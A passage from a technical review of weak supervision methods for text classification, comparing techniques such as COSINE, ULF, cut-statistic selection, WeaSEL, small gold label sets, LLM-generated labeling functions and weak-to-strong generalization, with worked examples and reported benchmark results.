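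The other parts of COSINE can't supply this evidence. If the pseudolabels follow the keywords, the contrastive term only makes the two keyword groups more compact. Yu and colleagues found that self-training cannot undo the damage if the initial phase runs too long, and on IMDb the model began to overfit after 240 steps. They also report that more confident predictions on IMDb are generally more accurate, but the seed-word experiments showed that this need not hold once a model has learned the keywords.

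Stephan and colleagues report that COSINE raises the average score of RoBERTa trained on majority-vote labels from 77.69 to 83.69 across eight WRENCH datasets. Nearly half of this gain comes from Spouse, where F1 rises from 17.99 to 40.50. The average gain on the other seven datasets is 3.6 points. COSINE also raises SepLL's average from 83.14 to 84.70, mostly through gains of about 4 points each on IMDb and Yelp.

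However, a model that performs badly before COSINE still performs badly after it. With data programming's labels for the SMS messages, RoBERTa's F1 is 28.25 before COSINE and 31.71 after it. With majority-vote labels for the same messages, F1 rises from 94.17 to 96.67. COSINE's gains also depend on gold validation data, as do those of the other methods that Zhu and colleagues tested.

### Holding out labeling functions

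Another way to get independent evidence is to check each labeling function with a classifier that has never seen its labels. *ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) adapts cross-validation for this purpose. Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random, trains a classifier on most of them and predicts labels for the rest. If a prediction contradicts a held-out label, the label may be wrong.

A random split works poorly for errors that follow a rule. In the four-keyword version of the running example, "incredible" supplies 50 positive labels, and 45 of them are correct. With a random split into five parts, each held-out review with "incredible" is checked by a classifier trained on about 40 others, all labeled positive. If the classifiers have learned the keyword, they label all 50 reviews positive and miss the five wrong labels.

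Now hold out the whole "incredible" function and train on the labels from "brilliant", "horrible" and "tedious". The classifier has to judge "an incredible mess" by its other words. Suppose that it gets 80% of the held-out reviews right, whatever their class:

| | Positive | Negative | Implied accuracy of "incredible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True classes | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Predictions, random split | 50 | 0 | 100% |
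| Predictions, function held out | 37 | 13 | 74% |

The second classifier catches four of the five errors, but it also contradicts nine correct labels. This is one reason to use the predictions to adjust the function as a whole instead of relabeling each review. ULF does this, and it counts only confident predictions to limit the effect of the classifier's mistakes. A prediction counts if its probability exceeds the average probability of the predicted class among examples with that weak label.

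ULF then mixes the new estimate with the original rule. If both get equal weight, a vote from "incredible" changes from 1 for positive and 0 for negative to 0.87 and 0.13. If a vote from "tedious" now counts as 0.05 for positive and 0.95 for negative, a review with both words scores 0.92 for positive and 1.08 for negative. Before, it was a tie that would be settled at random. In the YouTube data, one comment that asks viewers to subscribe to a singer's channel had two votes for spam and two for ham. After the adjustment, it scored 2.42 for spam and 1.58 for ham.

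A covered review with only one vote usually keeps its label, though. "An incredible mess" still scores 0.87 for positive, so a classifier can reproduce the label from the keyword. ULF resembles a label model in this respect, but unlike a label model, it can estimate a function's accuracy even if the function never overlaps with others. It needs several functions per class. In the original running example, holding out "incredible" would leave no positive training labels.

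The experiments only partly support holding out whole functions. With logistic regression on four datasets, ULF averaged 65.1 when it held out whole functions, compared with 70.3 when it used random splits and 65.8 for plain majority vote. The best version, which averaged 72.8, holds out *signatures*, which are exact combinations of matching functions. It might hold out comments that match only "my" while it trains on those that match both "my" and "subscribe". The classifier can therefore still learn that "my" goes with spam, so this version's success isn't clear evidence that its higher score comes from hiding the trigger.

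Sedova and Roth attribute the poor result of holding out whole functions to re-estimating an example several times when several functions match it. Holding out a function also removes every example it matches, which can leave little training data. But holding out functions beat random splits by 1.0 and 2.9 points when they applied it to two older methods for finding label errors.

With fine-tuned language models, ULF averages 68.4 on six datasets, compared with 61.4 for majority vote and 64.5 for majority vote with COSINE. But the 68.4 uses the best of four set-ups for each dataset, and three of the four include COSINE. Without COSINE, ULF averages about 63.5, so ULF itself adds about 2 points over majority vote. Each score comes from a single run.

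### Keeping labels that neighbors share

A pretrained representation can also provide evidence about which weak labels are correct before any training on them. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) use it to rank the covered examples with the *cut statistic*, a 2004 method for finding mislabeled data, and train only on the best-ranked ones.

The method links each covered example to its 20 nearest neighbors in a representation such as BERT's. A link is "cut" if the two examples have different weak labels. Closer neighbors count for more, but if all links count equally, the score is

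Z = (J − μ) / σ,

where J is the number of cut links, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that J would have if the labels were random but equally frequent overall.

With 20 links and two equally common labels, μ is 10 and σ is about 2.2. An enthusiastic review that contains "incredible" and has two cut links scores −3.6. A review that says "an incredible mess", whose neighbors are mostly complaints, has 14 cut links and scores 1.8, so it is among the first examples removed. The comparison with chance matters when one class is rare. If 90% of the labels were negative, a negative review with two cut links would score 0, because random labels would also give it two on average.

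Lang and colleagues tested 70 combinations of dataset, label model and end model from WRENCH. Selection improved accuracy in 61 of them, and the average gain was 3.65 points. The gains were largest when the labels were poor. On SemEval, for example, selection raised the accuracy of BERT trained on data programming's labels from 72.0 to 91.1. With majority-vote labels, the average gain was 2.8 points, and RoBERTa with selection averaged 84.3 across seven datasets, compared with 81.3 without selection and 84.5 with COSINE. That is a good result for a method that trains once and ignores examples no labeling function covers.

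The researchers used gold validation data to choose what share of labels to keep, though 100 examples were enough. A fixed share of 60% gave a median gain of 1.7 points, but they identified that share from the same experiments. Keeping too few labels hurts performance because the training set becomes small and can lose its class balance.

When Lang and colleagues gave the most suspicious Yelp reviews the majority label of their neighbors, the labels mostly didn't become more accurate. Relabeling this way assumes that a review among complaints is probably a complaint. That assumption may fail near the boundary between classes, where weak labels may be wrong for most of the hard examples. A correct label there would differ from its neighbors' labels, so relabeling would add an error, which is worse than losing the example by discarding it.

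Selection avoids this loop because it uses a representation that existed before the weak labels and hasn't learned the keyword rule. It works only if neighbors in that representation tend to share a class rather than a keyword. If the representation is word counts, the neighbors of "an incredible mess" might be other reviews with "incredible", nearly all labeled positive, so its wrong positive label would look correct. Better representations help. On IMDb, the end model reached 81.9% accuracy when selection used ordinary BERT and 87.2% when it used a BERT already trained on gold sentiment labels from another dataset.

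Even perfect selection leaves the shortcut in place. If selection kept the 170 correct labels in the running example and dropped the 30 wrong ones, every remaining review with "incredible" would be positive and every one with "horrible" negative. The two-word classifier would still fit the training set perfectly. A classifier that always predicts the true class would also fit it perfectly, instead of having a training error of 15%. Which of the two training produces would then depend on other factors, such as pretraining.

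Lang and colleagues also prove a bound on the end model's error that is roughly proportional to

1 / [(1 − α − γ)√*n*],

where *n* is the number of labels kept, and α and γ are the shares of positive and negative weak labels that are wrong. In the running example, α + γ is 0.3. Keeping 60% of the labels raises the bound by 29% because there is less data. If selection removed every error, the bound would fall by 10% overall. If it only halved both error rates, the bound would rise by 6%. So selection has to be quite accurate, or the labels quite noisy, to make up for the lost data. But the theorem assumes that, within each class, the classifier's input is independent of what the labeling functions read, which rules out overfitting to the triggers.

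### Training two networks to agree

*End-to-End Weak Supervision* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) learns the labels and the classifier together instead of alternating between them. Its method, WeaSEL, has an *encoder* that takes an example's features and votes and gives each labeling function a weight for that example. A softmax turns the total weight of the votes for each class into a label. The classifier, called the *end model*, takes only the features. Each network trains to match the other's current output, which it treats as a fixed target.

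At the start, the weights are nearly equal, so the labels are close to a majority vote. With four functions, the weights add up to 2. In the review of the thriller with the "horrible, brilliant villain", each of the two words starts with a weight of 0.5, so the label is 50% positive. If the end model has learned that the rest of the review is praise, the encoder can change the weights to 0.4 for "horrible" and 1.6 for "brilliant", which makes the label 77% positive. A label model like Snorkel's can't do this, because it gives a function the same accuracy on every review.

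When an example gets only one vote, the encoder can give that vote little or no weight but can't reverse it, because the weights can't be negative. "An incredible mess" therefore always gets a label between 50% and 88% positive.

Nothing in the loss favors the true class over the keywords. If the end model detects "incredible" and the encoder gives the labeling function for that word its full weight, the two networks' outputs match very well. Rühling Cachay and colleagues saw degenerate solutions when they trained for too many epochs. Their main remedy is to stop early, using a small validation set. When no validation set is available, they recommend a setting that spreads the weights over several functions, which makes it harder to fit any single function but slightly lowers accuracy.

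WeaSEL had the best score in four of its five original comparisons. The 6.1-point lead that the paper emphasises, on Amazon reviews, is over other label models; an end model trained on majority-vote labels came within 2.4 points. In another test, one function always gave the true label, and another voted at random and was duplicated up to 2,000 times. WeaSEL still matched training on gold labels, while Snorkel's label model did no better than chance. But the random votes were unrelated to the text, so the end model could not learn to agree with them, as it easily can with a function that votes on a keyword.

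Later results are much worse. In the comparison by Stephan and colleagues, WeaSEL performs about as well as majority vote on IMDb, Yelp, YouTube and AGNews, but its F1 is 2.94 on SMS and zero on Spouse, and its average is 58.77. Sedova and Roth also found low scores on those two datasets. Rühling Cachay and colleagues had reported an F1 of 51.98 on Spouse with a different end model, so the method seems fragile.

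### Repairing the rules

A few gold labels can break the loop more directly, because they don't depend on the labeling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions With Limited Labeled Data* (2025) uses them to correct the functions. In its main example, a function labels Amazon reviews positive if they contain "star" or "stars", which is right for "five stars" but wrong for "one star". The system, RuleCleaner, adds a condition so that the function labels a review negative if it also contains "one".

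RuleCleaner first looks for the fewest votes to change on the gold examples so that every example has enough votes, enough of those votes are correct, and every function is accurate enough. In a case with three examples, three functions and thresholds of 50%, this takes four changes. The general problem is computationally hard, but an exact solution is practical for up to about 200 gold examples. RuleCleaner then adds conditions to each function until the function produces the chosen votes, and tries to add as few as possible.

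Unlike ULF, RuleCleaner can reverse the label of an example with a single vote, but it risks overfitting to the gold examples. Another function votes negative on words such as "money", so it mislabels a review that begins "yes, get it!" and praises a pool as money well spent. RuleCleaner repairs the function by making it vote positive when "yes" appears. The "one star" repair should work on new reviews, but this one seems to rely on a coincidence in a single review.

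The paper reports more accurate labels in tests on 11 datasets. An end model could still overfit to the repaired rules, though it would copy fewer errors.

*Self-training with Weak Supervision* instead uses a small gold set to help decide how much to trust each rule. Its method, ASTRA, first trains a *student* classifier on the gold labels alone, before it is exposed to the rules' mistakes. The student then predicts pseudolabels, including for examples no rule covers, and a *teacher* network weighs these against the rules' votes for each example. The student next trains on the teacher's labels. Lang and colleagues added the cut statistic to ASTRA and, with the smallest gold set they tried, raised its accuracy on SemEval from 82.7% to 91.1%. On TREC, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 1.2.

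## What a small set of hand labels adds

Most methods that train only on weak labels still need some gold labels. COSINE, WeaSEL and the cut statistic, for example, use gold validation data to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu and colleagues asked whether training the classifier directly on those gold labels would work better.

### Gold labels used for validation

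The validation sets in WRENCH are large, with 2,500 reviews for IMDb and 12,000 articles for AGNews. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the validation sets alone, it beat six weakly supervised methods in all but one case across eight datasets.

Without gold validation labels, the five methods in the early-stopping experiment barely beat the weak labels. A handful of gold examples usually restored the advantage, and the gains mostly leveled off at about 30 examples per class. The five methods were plain fine-tuning, COSINE, BOND (a self-training method similar to COSINE), L2R (which uses the validation set to weight the weakly labeled examples), and MLC (which uses it to correct their labels).

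It may be possible to stop training at the right time without gold labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) chooses the stopping point by tracking how much a model's predictions on the training set change. They change least just before the model overfits to wrong labels. It is unclear whether this works for keyword errors, which a model can learn as quickly as the correct labels.

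### Ten examples per class

A fairer test gives weak supervision and direct training the same small number of gold examples. Zhu and colleagues let COSINE use them for validation and trained RoBERTa on them without weak labels. They did not tune the settings for direct training, and they also tried versions of it that update only a small part of the network, such as LoRA and adapters.

COSINE did better with fewer than five examples per class. With ten, LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets, so on IMDb, training on 20 gold reviews worked better than using them as validation data for 20,000 weakly labeled ones. On the fourth, AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about 1% at 20 examples per class, although adapters beat COSINE. On the two relation classification datasets, it took 10 to 20 examples per class to beat COSINE.

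For tagging names in text, 50 hand-labeled sentences were enough on the CoNLL-03 dataset, but OntoNotes, which has 18 types of name, needed 400. That is 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences that COSINE used.

A small gold set avoids the keyword problem because its labels don't come from keywords. Of 20 random film reviews from the running example, only about four would contain "incredible" or "horrible", so a classifier would have to use other words to fit the remaining labels. Twenty reviews are too few to learn which words express praise, but RoBERTa learned much of this in pretraining.

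### Weak labels first, then gold

It is also possible to train on both kinds of label. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weak labels, using the gold examples to decide when to stop, and then continued training on the gold examples alone. *Stronger Than You Think* repeated the experiment on six of the datasets and got similar results. These are its accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Gold only, 5 per class | Weak only | Weak, then gold | Gold only, 50 per class | Weak only | Weak, then gold |
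|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| SemEval | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |
| Average | 65.6 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 87.8 |

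The "weak only" models also use the gold examples, but only for early stopping. SemEval's validation set is too small to provide 50 examples per class, so its last three figures must come from fewer examples.

With five gold examples per class, adding weak labels raises average accuracy by 14 points over gold labels alone. With 50 per class, the gain is only 1.7 points, and more than half of it comes from SemEval. Continuing to train on very few gold examples can hurt performance. It did so here on AGNews and IMDb with five examples per class, but it made almost no difference on those datasets in the original experiment.

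Further training on gold labels largely removes the need for more elaborate methods. With it, plain fine-tuning matched or beat COSINE and L2R, which take much more computation.

Zhu and colleagues also tried mixing the gold examples into the weakly labeled data, and using them for half of every training batch. Both usually did worse than training on weak labels first and gold labels afterward. A likely reason is that training on mixed data keeps rewarding the model for predicting the keywords' labels, including the wrong ones.

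Gold labels can also improve the weak labels themselves. The search system in *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) measures how reliable each labeling function is with hundreds to thousands of gold labels, which take an annotation team a few hours to produce. Measuring a rare function takes many gold labels, since one that votes on 2% of examples would need about 5,000 random gold examples to get 100 votes. Weighting the functions more accurately also doesn't make their trigger words any worse at predicting the merged label.

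### Gold examples that contradict the rules

Zhu and colleagues' most direct evidence on overfitting to labeling functions comes from varying which gold examples they trained on. They defined the *agreement ratio* as the share of gold examples whose weak label is correct. They changed this ratio while keeping the number of gold examples fixed, and trained on weak labels first, then on gold ones.

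Accuracy was highest when about half of the weak labels were correct and fell substantially when more than 70% were correct. Even when every gold label contradicted the weak label, results were still decent on most datasets, but not on TREC.

The running example suggests why gold labels that contradict a labeling function help. Suppose a logistic regression has learned a weight of 4 for "incredible" and gives no weight to the other words in reviews that contain it. It gives these reviews a 98% probability of being positive. If a gold label confirms this, the error is only 0.018, so training hardly changes the model. If the gold label for "an incredible mess" is negative, the error is 0.982, about 55 times as large. Training then lowers the weights of both "incredible" and "mess", so the model relies less on the keyword and starts to treat "mess" as a sign of a bad review.

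A model trained on a gold set made up entirely of contradictions could learn the opposite rule, that "incredible" means a review is negative. It would then do very badly on ordinary reviews. Most datasets gave decent results, which suggests that the models learned from other parts of the text.

Another possible explanation is that examples with wrong weak labels are harder, and that hard examples are more useful whatever the model learned before. One could test this by training a model on the same gold sets without first training it on weak labels. If the agreement ratio mattered just as much, correcting the rules would not explain the effect.

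The result is also hard to apply, because people can't tell that a weak label is wrong until they label the example by hand. A random sample has an agreement ratio equal to the accuracy of the weak labels, which is above 70% on AGNews, IMDb, Yelp and SemEval. If 80% of weak labels are correct, getting 50 contradictions and 50 agreements takes about 250 hand labels, 150 of which go unused. The experiment does not show that discarding those 150 is better than training on all 250.

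RuleCleaner, the system that repairs labeling functions, can also require more hand labels than it uses. *Refining Labeling Functions With Limited Labeled Data* tested it with up to 150 gold examples, half of which had wrong weak labels. With weak labels that were 80% accurate, finding 75 wrong ones would take about 375 hand labels. Labeling the examples that the cut statistic ranks as most suspicious might find them with fewer labels.

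### Harder tasks and better rules

*Stronger Than You Think* argues that weak supervision looks poor in these comparisons because the benchmarks are unrealistic. Most of their tasks have few classes and need no special expertise, and some of their labeling functions are badly written. The paper introduces BoxWRENCH, a benchmark with five harder tasks:

- Banking77 sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types.
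- Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories.
- MASSIVE sorts requests to a voice assistant into 18 or 60 types.
- ChemProt identifies relations between chemicals and proteins, with improved labeling functions.
- Claude9 finds eight kinds of unfair clause in websites' terms of service.

The main measure is the *crossover point*, the number of gold labels at which training on gold labels alone performs as well as the best use of weak labels. It is below 200 on four of the six older datasets. It is above 1,000 on Banking77 and Amazon31.

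The scores below are accuracy in percent, except for Claude9, where they are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Task | Gold labels | Weak, then gold | Gold only | Gold labels | Weak, then gold | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 75.2 | 57.1 | 1,000 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 5,805 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| MASSIVE, 18 types | 254 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 1,016 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
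| ChemProt | 200 | 68.5 | 58.5 | 1,607 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Claude9 | 50 | 34.5 | 16.5 | 200 | 58.2 | 34.7 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels for Banking77 is 13 per class, close to the ten per class that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on most text classification tasks. Even when the crossover comes late, the advantage of weak labels before it can be very small. On Amazon31, for example, they add 0.2 points at 5,805 gold labels.

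The comparisons also use gold labels differently. The figure of ten per class comes from tests in which COSINE used gold labels only for validation, whereas BoxWRENCH also trains the weakly supervised model on them. This matters on ChemProt, where the crossover in F1 is at about 1,600 labels, or 160 per class. Even with the original labeling functions and 50 gold examples per class, training on weak labels and then gold labels was 3 points more accurate than training on gold labels alone.

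Better labeling functions also helped on ChemProt. The original function for "not" also matched "notable", for example, and others ignored how far apart the chemical and protein were in the text. Fixing such problems raised the precision of the merged labels from 55% to 63%, slightly lowered coverage, and moved the F1 crossover from about 800 gold labels to 1,600. The improvement in accuracy was smaller.

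Claude9 is the strongest case for weak supervision. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so 200 random labels include fewer than about 20 unfair clauses of all types combined. Labeling functions can search thousands of sentences for these rare cases. The paper's text reports a 5% advantage, but its tables show more than 20 points of F1. Overall accuracy is almost the same with and without weak labels, so the benefit is in recognising the rare classes.

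### What labeling functions are worth in hand labels

The crossover point is a poor measure of what labeling functions save, because it compares two models with the same number of gold labels and leaves out the work of writing the functions for one of them. The number of extra gold labels that would have produced the same improvement is more useful for comparing costs.

On Banking77, training on weak labels and then on 250 gold labels gives 75.2% accuracy, the same as training on 500 gold labels alone, so the labeling functions are worth 250 gold labels at that point. Interpolating between the other results gives about 180 to 360 gold labels for Banking77, 90 to 200 for ChemProt, and at most about 180 for MASSIVE when training uses up to 1,016 gold labels. The estimate for Amazon31 is roughly 200 to 500, but it rests on very small differences in accuracy.

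The people who wrote the functions also looked at gold examples as they worked, 250 for each of these tasks but only 24 for Claude9. If they had to label those 250 examples just to write the functions, they could have trained on them directly and gained about as much. If the examples can also serve as training data, no extra labeling is needed. However, functions written to fit those examples probably agree with them unusually often, which may make the examples less useful for correcting the model.

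Suppose the functions are worth 200 gold labels and take 2.5 hours to write, the examples consulted are free, and both kinds of work cost the same per hour. The comparison then depends on how long it takes to label one example:

| Time per label | Time for 200 labels | Labels in 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 minutes | 900 |
| 1 minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | 150 |
| 5 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 30 |

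The two options cost the same when each label takes 45 seconds. Hand labeling is cheaper for film reviews and short questions, while labeling functions are cheaper for examples that an expert must read carefully. The estimated time to write the functions may be too low, since Banking77 has 209 of them. People who can both program and judge the examples may also charge more.

The figures of 10 seconds and 2.5 hours come from a user study in the Snorkel paper, whose result was more favorable to labeling functions. Ratner and colleagues taught biomedical researchers to write labeling functions for the marriage task in a seven-hour day that included 2.5 hours of writing time. The resulting models averaged an F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of hand labels, or about 2,520 examples. But these neural networks lacked RoBERTa's pretraining, so they needed more labels,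 and only about 210 of the 2,520 examples would have been married pairs.

Medical images are at the other extreme. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, used about 14 labeling functions per task to label X-rays, head scans and recordings of brain activity from their written reports. Each task took less than eight hours of clinicians' time. On average, the classifiers came within 1.75 AUC points of classifiers trained on hand labels that had taken physician-years to produce.

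Reusing labeling functions also reduces the work they require. *Stronger Than You Think* translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English, labeled them with the existing English functions, and trained classifiers on the original text. The crossover was above 1,000 gold labels in both languages. Hand labeling would take new work whenever existing labeled examples didn't carry over to a new language or set of classes.

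### Stronger pretrained models

More capable models need fewer gold labels, which should reduce the value of weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this with weak labels from a small language model instead of labeling functions. They assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a gold one and looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget. For Llama-3 8B, trained on weak labels and then gold ones, the averages over three tasks were:

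| Budget, in gold labels | Best accuracy | Weak share of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At the budget of 257, this means roughly 135 gold labels and 1,200 weak ones. The tasks have two classes, so weak labels still helped when there were about 67 gold labels per class. But the assumed price of weak labels leaves out the 8,000 gold labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model, so it understates their cost.

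Larger models needed fewer gold labels. On a broad set of exam questions, 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 were mostly enough for the 70B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten gold examples, although differences in how OpenAI trains and fine-tunes its models may partly explain this.

Mallen and Belrose also tried hand-labeling the examples on which the model was least certain after training on weak labels. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at the 257 budget, which is within the variation between runs. This method might work poorly for keyword rules, because a model that has learned to treat "incredible" as positive would be very confident about "an incredible mess", and the example wouldn't be selected for hand labeling.

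Results from 2026 still favor finishing training on gold labels alone. *khammoon* (2026), which splits Thai text into its smallest meaningful units, was first trained on labels from a language model. Correcting those labels raised F1 from 0.977 to 0.996. After further training on human labels, F1 was about 0.997 whether or not the earlier labels had been corrected. Mixing language-model labels into this last stage lowered F1, and uncorrected labels lowered it most. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) also trains on hand labels last, using 50 to 100 images to correct systematic labeling errors.

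Mixing had similar drawbacks for tweets about computer security. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 1,497 human labels, on 11,451 labels from a language model, and on both together. Human labels alone gave the best F1 for three models, and the combination was best for the fourth. They did not try training on the two sets in sequence, which might have made better use of the larger one.

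Gold labels from a related task can also help. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on labeled exam questions to predict when a weak model's answer is correct, then used it to select weak labels on other multiple-choice datasets. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% after training on the selected labels, 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% with gold labels. It had scored 79.4% before this training, so even the random weak labels provided most of the gain. The selection network was less reliable when the new task had a different format, such as chess puzzles instead of multiple-choice questions.

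## Language models as writers of rules and as labelers

In most of the studies so far, people wrote the labeling functions. A language model can now write them instead, or label the examples itself. This saves work but changes what a classifier trained on the labels could overfit to.

### Three arrangements

A language model can write labeling functions as code. Given a description of the film review task, it might write a function that votes positive if a review contains "incredible" or "must-see". The function runs without the language model, and anyone can read its trigger words. A classifier can overfit to those words just as it can to keywords that a person chose.

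Prompts can also serve as labeling functions, as in *Language Models in the Loop*. For each film review, a user might ask the model several questions, such as whether the reviewer recommends the film or praises the acting. Each answer is a vote, except "unclear", which is an abstention, and majority vote or a label model combines the votes. The labeling-function signal is whatever in the review leads the model to answer "yes", such as a polite tone, and there is no list of these triggers to consult.

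Finally, the language model can label every example itself. Coverage is then 100%, and there are no conflicting votes to learn from. The classifier could overfit to any systematic error in the labels. For example, if the language model tends to label sarcastic praise as positive, the classifier may learn to do the same.

### How EXPONA generates labeling functions

Lam and colleagues call their 2026 system EXPONA. It needs a description of the task, unlabeled examples and gold labels for about 1.5% of the dataset. It builds three kinds of labeling function, with up to 20 of each for most datasets:

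- *Surface functions* are keyword and pattern rules that GPT-4.1 writes from the task description and the names of the classes.
- *Structural functions* are simple classifiers that use word counts. Each one trains on a random part of the gold examples.
- *Semantic functions* are small neural networks that train on BERT's representations of the gold examples.

A language model therefore writes only about a third of the functions. The others are classifiers, and each votes only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. EXPONA picks the threshold that maximises

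(1 + β²) × P × C / (β²P + C),

where P is the share of the function's votes that are correct, C is its coverage, and β is 0.1. This strongly favors precision. A function that is right 95% of the time on 40% of examples scores 0.94, while one that is right 85% of the time on 90% of examples scores only 0.85.

EXPONA then drops functions that are less than 90% as accurate as the best one of their kind, and generates replacements. The rest is the usual pipeline, with Snorkel's label model and a small neural network as the end model. The estimates of precision and accuracy are probably too high, because they use gold examples on which the classifiers partly trained. The YouTube dataset has only 18 such examples.

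The table gives the average F1 across classes, in percent, weighted by class size. Alchemist and DataSculpt are earlier systems in which a language model writes the labeling functions. "Gold only" is a small network trained on just the gold examples.

| Dataset | Gold examples | Gold only | Alchemist | DataSculpt | EXPONA | EXPONA's weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 18 | 71.3 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
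| SMS | 77 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 86.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| IMDb | 375 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Yelp | 570 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 36.6 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| Clickbait headlines | 480 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| AGNews | 1,800 | 80.5 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Financial comments | 87 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| ChemProt | 241 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 50.9 |
| MASSIVE | 337 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 72.0 |
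| PubMed | 750 | 80.6 | 76.6 | 68.5 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| Paper abstracts | 503 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Average | – | 72.7 | 70.4 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 80.5 |

EXPONA has the best or tied-best score on every dataset. But it beats training on the gold examples alone by an average of only 4.1 points, and about 60% of that lead comes from YouTube and the financial comments, which have very few gold examples. On the other nine datasets, the lead averages 2.0 points. Alchemist and DataSculpt do worse on average than training on the gold examples alone.

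The end model also scores higher than its weak labels on only two of the eleven datasets. The comparison is rough, because the label scores come from the training data and the end-model scores from the test data, but it shows little sign of pseudolabel correction. The merged labels already combine dozens of functions, many of which use the whole text, so a single small network may not improve on them much.

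These extra functions help with one Yelp review, which reports that a shop has closed to the public although its website still lists opening hours. Alchemist's rules look for phrases such as "terrible" and "rude staff", so none of them votes, but several of EXPONA's functions correctly vote negative. However, a classifier trained on their votes could also copy their mistakes, which don't come from any one word. If the end model also uses BERT's representations, it can easily reproduce the semantic functions.

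Lam and colleagues measure coverage, label quality and the F1 of the end model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *DALL*, a system in which people and a language model write labeling functions by filling in a template instead of writing code. They evaluate accuracy, labeling time and usability. None of these measures shows how much a classifier relies on the generated rules. Changing the trigger words at test time would show this for the keyword rules.

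*ScriptoriumWS* (2025), which uses code-generation models to write labeling functions, reports promising results against the human-written functions in WRENCH. Those functions may be a weak baseline, since *Stronger Than You Think* argues that the functions in existing benchmarks are often poorly written.

### Prompts that share their mistakes

Prompted labeling functions are useful together only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this with nine language models that judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

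9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On about half of these items, the models answered "contradiction" when another class was correct.

As with copied keyword rules, this agreement would lead a label model that assumes independence to overestimate accuracy. Suppose three prompts are each right 80% of the time on a balanced two-class task, so that *a*, in the triplet method's notation, is 0.6. If their errors were independent, the average product of two votes would be 0.36. With an error correlation of 0.391, the average is 0.36 + 0.391 × 0.64 = 0.61. The triplet method then estimates *a* as √0.61 = 0.78, an accuracy of 89% instead of 80%.

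*SALUS* reduces this problem by using language models from different providers. It finds wrong annotations in database-query benchmarks with an F1 of 0.919, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of its four models. Part of the gain may come from a later step that learns which model to trust for each type of query. The paper also calculates that if four independent models are each right 65% of the time, they will all agree on a wrong answer at most 1.5% of the time. The results from the nine judges suggest that the real figure could be much higher.

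### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong language model would copy the mistakes of a weaker one that labeled its training data. They wanted to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They fine-tuned a small model on gold labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on gold labels to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* is

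(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75%, and the larger model trained on gold labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. On 22 text classification datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labelers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest labelers, but more than 40% when the labeler and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

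When the student was much stronger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose early in training and then began to fall well before it had seen every example once. The student must therefore have been learning patterns in the labeler's errors rather than memorising individual labels. On the text datasets, choosing the stopping point with gold labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 more than choosing it with weak labels.

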